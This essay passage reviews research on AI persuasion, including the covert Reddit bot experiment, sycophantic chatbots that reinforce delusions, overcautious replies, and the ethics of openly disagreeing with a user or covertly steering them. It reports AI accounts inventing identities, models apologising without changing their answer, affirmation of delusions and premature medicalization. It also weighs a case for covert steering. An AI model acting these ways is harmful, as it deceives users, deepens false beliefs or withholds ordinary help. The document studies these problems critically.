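From November 2024 to March 2025, the Zurich team ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that AI models wrote sixteen possible replies to each post, another model ranked them, and the top-ranked reply was posted after a random delay. Some replies took account of the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their earlier posts. According to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment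 on Reddit users without consent*, the accounts posed as people such as a sexual assault survivor and a domestic violence counsellor. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), noted that the researchers reviewed the comments before posting, so they had let the invented identities through.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members in April. The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to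 Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

Jaidka and Ahmed used another AI model to code the 1,532 comments that the moderators released. They found that 43% claimed some identity and 65% appealed to first-hand experience, which no AI could have had. The comments also cited outside sources far more often than human comments on the forum did.

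The experiment provides almost no evidence about whether AI correction makes beliefs more accurate. Forum members can award a mark called a delta to a comment that changes their view, and the AI accounts received some. But a delta shows only that someone changed their mind, whether or not the new view was more accurate. Many of the disputes also had no right answer, such as one in which an AI comment defended the seasoning of Costco's chicken. The experiment wasn't epistemic paternalism either, because the researchers wanted to measure persuasion and weren't trying to improve anyone's beliefs.

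The r/ChangeMyView experiment is relevant to consent. People who post there have asked strangers to argue with them, which is about as clear an invitation to persuade as anyone gives. Many still felt wronged, because they hadn't agreed to invented witnesses or to a model guessing their ethnicity. If an invitation to persuade doesn't cover such methods, a request for a list of lottery numbers can hardly cover secretly rearranging it.

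### People who have refused correction

Outside Reddit, participants consented to these experiments, which is an ethical strength but also the main limitation of the experiments as evidence about unwanted correction. Costello and colleagues warned participants in the 2026 studies that what they read might not be accurate. All participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also gave informed consent. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), which used quiz questions, the researchers also revealed the correct answers afterwards where there were any. Participants in such studies have set aside time, usually for pay, to read what an AI tells them. None of these studies corrected people who had asked not to be corrected.

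The effect on someone who has refused correction could be smaller, because people may hold their beliefs more firmly when others ignore their wishes. It could also be much the same, since people who knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds changed them nearly as much as the rest did. But those people could have left, and by staying they more or less accepted the attempt, which is very different from having refused it.

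The participants most like the lottery asker may be the ones who dropped out. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, 18 of the 354 people assigned to a full conversation about their theory dropped out after it began, compared with 3 of the 367 who received a single message. Some may have had a bad connection or run out of time, but others probably didn't want to hear more. Costello and colleagues checked that counting all the dropouts as unchanged in their beliefs would barely alter the average, but this can't show how those people would have responded if the AI had continued.

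Researchers could study refusal directly by telling volunteers that an AI will sometimes ignore their instructions, then letting them ask questions and say whether they want corrections. They could randomly assign those who refuse to get either a bare answer or an answer with a sentence of correction. They could then measure the false belief a month later, test whether people can apply the correction to a roulette wheel, and see whether they still trust the AI enough to ask it things. The study would still have a weakness, because all the volunteers would have agreed beforehand to let the AI ignore a refusal, and the people who mind that most would presumably not sign up.

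## What AI models do when a user refuses correction or is losing touch with reality

Researchers know more about what models do when a user won't accept an answer than about how people respond to a correction they have refused.

### When a user objects

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 210 questions about subjects such as health, law, politics and history. The questions were split equally between requests for facts, explanations and advice. After each answer, a scripted user objected. Some objections disputed the answer, from a mild "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Others attacked the model's sources, its competence or its right to give advice. Matching questions with suitable objections gave 2,310 scenarios. Another AI model classified the 32,340 replies.

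The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different claim in 1.5%. They validated the user, for example with praise or an apology, in 85% of replies, and pushed back openly in only 2%. A third of replies contained an explicit apology, but 59% of those still kept the claim. One model responded to an objection with "You are right! The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. My apologies for the error", although its original answer was also 1989. A user who reads only the apology could easily think the model has changed its answer.

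GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies and DeepSeek 7B, a small model, in 40%. Size doesn't explain the differences between models, since some small models kept their claims and some leading ones often dropped theirs. Models referred the user to an outside expert or source in 28% of replies about advice, but in only 6% of replies about facts and 3% of those about explanations. The figure was 57% for health advice and 49% for legal advice, where there is an obvious professional to recommend, but about 14% for advice on politics or religion.

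None of these figures measures how often the models responded well. The scripted user objected to every answer, right or wrong, and never gave a reason. Alnasser and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the original factual answers were correct, so a model that dropped a factual claim was usually making a mistake. But real users are more likely to object to a wrong answer than to a right one. Suppose a model is right 96% of the time, and users dispute half of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. If it never gave way, it would be defending a wrong answer in about 29% of disputes.

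Advice is even harder to score. In one scenario, a model suggested painkillers such as ibuprofen to someone with frequent migraines, who objected that this could cause real harm. The model apologised and said that migraines three or four times a week need a medical evaluation. This counts as abandoning the claim, but the second answer is probably better, since taking painkillers very often can itself cause headaches. Referring someone to a lawyer can likewise be responsible, or just a way to get out of an awkward conversation.

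Disputing an answer also differs from refusing correction, because a user who says "That's completely false" is still inviting a reply and one who says "don't lecture me" is not. In the experiment, the objection closest to a refusal was that the model wasn't qualified to advise, and it made models give up their advice more than any other objection did. Giving way may be respectful when someone has told an AI that its advice is unwelcome, even though it might look like weakness.

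### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

So far the person asking about the lottery has been a competent adult. If they instead wrote that the overdue numbers were messages meant only for them, and that they hadn't slept for four days, "Don't lecture me" would carry less weight, because the refusal might be a symptom. Soft paternalism, which allows interference only when someone's capacity to decide is impaired, is easiest to justify here.

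*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how often conversations like this happen, using 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025 and a tool that kept the raw text private. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on how likely the AI's replies were to distort the user's beliefs. Mild cases included letting a minor factual error pass, while severe cases included confirming a delusion or making up information.

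About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, got the severe rating. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe ones. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on it. In the worrying conversations, the AI often agreed too readily with what the user already believed and seldom invented things. In one group of conversations, it told people that everyday coincidences proved someone was stalking them, and in another, that they were prophets or divine beings. Most users looked for this agreement and built on it, and the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on.

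These figures aren't counts of delusions, since the distortions were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling, such as whether someone's partner was a narcissist. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, so an error of one level could still confuse moderate with severe. Because Sharma and colleagues studied each conversation separately, they couldn't see what happened to anyone afterwards.

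They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a thumbs up more often than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when people had acted on the AI's guidance in ways they regretted, for instance by sending a message it had written. People don't regret a false belief while they still hold it. The people who leave ratings may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more sceptical reply. Even so, training a model to earn high ratings would do little to prevent such distortion.

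### Chatbots and delusions in 2025 and 2026

News reports call the most serious cases "AI psychosis". *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that this isn't a recognised diagnosis, and that nobody has established that chatbots cause psychosis. According to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of people becoming convinced of outlandish beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. Reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths, though some of those deaths might have happened anyway.

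CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* (2026) describes ChatGPT users whose delusions grew as the chatbot encouraged them. Dupré (2026), in *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic*, reports on a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fed the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who died by suicide in 2025. In another suit, a California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). The suits give only one side's claims, and OpenAI, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), asks people to reserve judgment because early court filings often leave out relevant facts.

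Chat logs provide more direct evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines conversations from people who had been through delusional spirals, one of whom died by suicide. The chatbots encouraged users' belief in their own greatness, the conversations were affectionate and intimate, and false ideas about AI being sentient were common.

Hospital records suggest that psychosis linked to chatbot use is rare among psychiatric patients and mostly affects people who are already becoming ill. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) summarises a study of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers found 28 such patients, 61% of whom were in their first episode. In 64% of the cases the chatbot had made existing symptoms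 worse, and it rarely triggered new ones. The true number may be higher, since doctors may not have asked every patient about chatbot use.

The Vanderbilt researchers also noted that 24 of the 28 cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for flattering its users. This is weak evidence against GPT-4o in particular, because more than half of the study period fell after the release and chatbot use was growing.

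### What OpenAI changed, and who objected

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that switched some conversations to a different model. In an explanation reproduced by Willison, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the system might pass a message to a model that would handle it with extra care. ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked.

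Many users were angry. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that they couldn't turn the system off, and quoted one complaining of "silent overrides". According to The Decoder, even harmless romantic language sometimes changed how ChatGPT behaved, so ordinary storytelling seemed to be treated as risky. A petition, *Bring Back Full Creative Freedom in ChatGPT* (2025), asked OpenAI to tell people when it rerouted their messages and to let them opt out.

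On 3 October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress better and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In deliberately difficult test conversations, the new model followed the company's guidelines 92% of the time, compared with 27% for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote both the guidelines and the test, but clinicians also preferred the new model's replies to those of GPT-4o.

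OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That was about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, although the company warned that its methods for finding such rare conversations also produce false alarms.

Later that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults. He presented this as treating adult users like adults (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). The principle is harder to apply to users who may be delusional, because an age check doesn't show whether someone is well.

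Users continued to complain about the tone of the replies. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* reported that users felt "infantilized" when ChatGPT assumed they were panicking, and that some had cancelled their subscriptions. In March 2026, OpenAI conceded in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* that the previous model could be overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about people's intentions or emotions. In one example, someone asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, and the old model began by assuring them that they weren't broken, while the new model went straight to answering the question.

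Two months later, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could carry short safety notes between conversations to detect risks that no single conversation would reveal. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says the aim is to do this without overreacting to ordinary conversations. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions on their own.

### Testing models on simulated delusions

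In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tested how 15 models from several companies respond as a user's delusion develops. They sent each model the same 30 messages, one for each day of an imaginary month. The simulated user starts stressed and curious about online tracking, and gradually becomes psychotic. Four trained psychology students rated whether each reply treated the messages as possible signs of mental illness.

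| Model | First day it treated the messages as possible illness | Days it advised a break from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | never | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of four models that never recognised the problem. The two GPT-5.1 models recognised it but never suggested that the user take a break from the AI, even though it had become part of the user's delusions.

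Sterna and colleagues criticise Claude Haiku 4.5 for the opposite mistake, which they call premature medicalization. On day 3, the user says he slept badly because he was thinking about being watched through his devices, and asks whether companies can track people closely enough to influence their habits. This is a sensible question from a worried person, since companies do track people closely and much advertising is meant to influence habits. But the model had already begun recommending that he stop talking to it and see a professional. The study tested each model in only one conversation, and the user's scripted messages didn't respond to what the model wrote, so another conversation might have gone differently.

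*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users who were distressed with matched users who were also deluded. With no special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 affirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller models in 53% to 61%. The models detected distress about as often in both groups, but some were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the deluded users to help. Prompting the models to assess distress before replying didn't solve this. Prompting them to check for delusions, with guidance on how to respond, worked better, though the weakest models' checks were unreliable.

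Claude Haiku 4.5 was therefore among the best models in one study and the most overcautious in the other. Both results could be right, because a model that readily treats users as delusional will seldom encourage a delusion but will also treat some people who are well as delusional.

### How much evidence of illness is enough

An AI has to judge a person's competence from text alone. It can't hear how fast they are talking or ask their family whether they have been eating. A message about being followed could come from someone in psychosis, a novelist, or a woman whose former husband really is following her.

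One argument for a low threshold is that someone whose crisis the AI misses may lose their job, their family or their life, while a well person who gets unneeded concern is usually just annoyed. Another is that by the time the evidence is clear, the belief has become fixed. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. They may ask a chatbot before they ask a doctor, and research that Sterna and colleagues cite suggests that therapy at this stage can prevent some people from becoming psychotic. The AI also can't stay out of it, because its own replies may be making things worse. A low threshold need not mean overriding anyone for long. Like Mill's bystander at the bridge, an AI can start by finding out more, such as how someone has been sleeping.

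Defenders of a high threshold can reply that crises are rare, so most alarms will be false. Suppose 70 of every 100,000 users are in crisis, which matches OpenAI's estimate, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 63 people in crisis and 999 who are well, so about 16 well people would be treated as ill for each person in crisis it finds.

Wrongly treating a user as ill can also harm them. A woman who reports a real stalker and is told that stress can make people feel watched has lost a chance of help, and perhaps some confidence in her own judgement. If users learn that mentioning a bad night's sleep prompts a lecture about mental health, some will stop mentioning it or move to a model with fewer safeguards. The AI would then be less able to help them if they did become ill.

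A strange belief doesn't prove that a person is incompetent. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* argues, like Batista and Griffiths, that an AI which keeps agreeing can mislead even a perfect reasoner. In such a case, the AI's replies are at fault, and the remedy is to change them rather than take decisions away from the user. Competence also depends on the decision being made. Someone who wrongly believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts may still be able to decide whether they want a comment on their lottery numbers.

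I think much of this dispute comes from treating the threshold for acting as a single number. If p is the probability that the user is in crisis, B the benefit of acting if they are, and C the harm if they aren't, the AI should act when the expected benefit, p × B, exceeds the expected harm, (1 − p) × C. This is true when p is greater than C / (B + C). The threshold therefore depends on what the AI proposes to do, because B and C differ from one action to another.

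| What the AI does | Benefit in a crisis (B) | Harm to a well person (C) | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says briefly that it disagrees | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Urges the user to see a doctor | 40 | 5 | 11% |
| Refuses to continue the conversation | 40 | 40 | 50% |

For the users the detector flagged, p is about 6%, which justifies only the brief disagreement. If the user has asked the AI not to correct them, the harm of disagreeing might double, which would raise the threshold to 9% and rule out even the brief disagreement. So a refusal still counts when competence is in doubt, though stronger signs of crisis can outweigh it. A defender of a low threshold would say that the benefit of seeing a doctor should be much higher than 40 because it can save a life. With a benefit of 1,000, the second threshold falls to 0.5%. But B has to account for how often the advice works, and many people in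 psychosis won't see a doctor just because a chatbot told them to.

An AI needs no threshold for declining to affirm a delusion. If it declines to tell someone they are a prophet, it is only being honest, and it can treat every user that way without deciding who is ill. Claude most often distorted people's beliefs by agreeing too readily, so honesty would prevent much of the harm. The results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that developers can largely achieve this.

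### Open disagreement and covert steering

An AI that suspects a user is delusional can tell them that it sees things differently. It could instead steer them without saying so, for example by changing the subject or leaving out facts that might strengthen the belief.

There is a reasonable case for covert steering here, and it is stronger than in the lottery example. Kitsik objects to hidden influence when open persuasion is possible, but someone in psychosis may be unable to weigh an open argument. Aquilina and colleagues note that psychiatrists question delusions cautiously because patients can become defensive and stop trusting them. A label such as "a safety model is answering this message" could also frighten someone who already thinks they are being watched.

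But if an AI covertly steers someone who fears that a hidden system is managing what they see, it makes that fear partly true. If they found out, they would have good reason to distrust the AI's advice to get help. Covert steering also makes false alarms harder to correct. If the AI says openly that it is worried, the novelist can explain that she is writing a thriller, and the woman with the stalker can mention the police report. Neither would know there was anything to explain if the AI quietly changed its answers. Making false alarms easier to correct is a large advantage of openness in the example above, where 94% of the people flagged are well.

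An AI can disagree openly without arguing. Clinical guidance recommends what Aquilina and colleagues call non-collusive empathy, which means taking the person's distress seriously without agreeing with the delusion. Their results suggest that an AI can do this, because the failures were associated with accepting the user's premises, not with emotional warmth. OpenAI published a sample reply to someone who believes that planes are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. It acknowledges their fear, states that "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts", and suggests people they could talk to. It doesn't argue about what they saw in the sky. The reply is long and rather emphatic, but the user can see exactly where the AI disagrees.

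OpenAI's switching system falls between open and covert. The company announced it, and ChatGPT would identify the active model when asked, but few people ask about a change they haven't noticed. Telling users about each switch, as the petition requested, would address much of the complaint about secrecy. The request for an opt-out is harder, because someone who is becoming ill may be especially keen to use it.

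Prior consent could help with that. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact for ChatGPT to notify if they seemed to need support. People could decide while they were well what should happen if they later became unable to judge. But this would do little for people like most of the Vanderbilt patients, who were in their first episode and may have had no reason to plan for one.
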